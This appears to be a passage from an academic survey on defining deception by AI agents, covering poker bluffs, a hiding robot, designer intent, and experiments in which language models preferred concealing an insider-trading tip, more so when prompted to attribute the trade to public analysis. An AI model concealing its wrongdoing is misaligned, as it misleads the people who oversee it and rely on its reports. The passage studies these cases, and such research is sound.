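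The strongest reason for a narrower definition is that it helps predict what an agent will do next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. An agent that aims to give its target a false belief should try another signal when the first one fails, and should stop when the target already knows the truth. Signalling theorists can reply that this describes only one, especially flexible, kind of deceiver.

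### Does a bluff deceive an opponent that expects it?

A solver's bluff works only because the opponent cannot see its cards. One could object that the opponent is uncertain rather than deceived. In Kuhn poker, an opponent who holds a queen and knows the equilibrium strategy correctly gives a bet a 1/4 chance of being a bluff. The other three bets in four come from a king, and each correctly raises the opponent's estimate that the solver holds a king from 1/2 to 3/4, so on average a bet informs the opponent.

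Fallis and Lewis's definition applies to each individual signal. When the player bets with a jack, the bet moves the opponent's estimate away from the truth, even if the opponent knows the bluffing rate. They argue that deception should be possible at the poker table even if the receiver knows that the sender engages in it. Under Ettinger and Jehiel's definition, the bluff does not deceive an opponent that understands the strategy, because this opponent makes no erroneous inference.

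### Is a partner model only engineered prediction?

Wagner and Arkin gave their hiding robot its goal, its possible signals and its model of how seekers interpret them. A critic could say that the researchers deceived the seeker and the robot only performed the calculations. Danaher makes a similar point about robots in general, whose ulterior goals may belong to their designers. Shkolnikov compares a language model to a person reading from a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the scriptwriter devised the strategy.

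The tests above concern how an agent selects its signals, so the objection about where its strategy came from does not affect them. A human spy who follows orders still deceives, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system. The hider did not choose its goal, but it worked out which false signal would suit a particular seeker. A fixed script would need a separate instruction for every case to do the same.

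Shkolnikov's experiments show that giving a model a plan for concealment has an effect beyond giving it a goal. In one version of the trading story, the model had a reason to protect its gains and learned that admitting the tip would forfeit them. In another, the prompt also included an instruction to attribute the trade to public analysis, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even without that instruction, the models might have drawn on similar stories in their training data, so the experiment can't show that they invented the strategy.

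*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) judges intent by a system's design, not by what the finished system intends. An outcome is intentional if the algorithm was structured to cause it. By this standard, Aitchison and colleagues' red player deceives intentionally because its bonus rewarded misleading others, even though the finished player has no partner model. Floreano and colleagues' robots do not deceive intentionally, because the researchers rewarded only finding food and avoiding poison.
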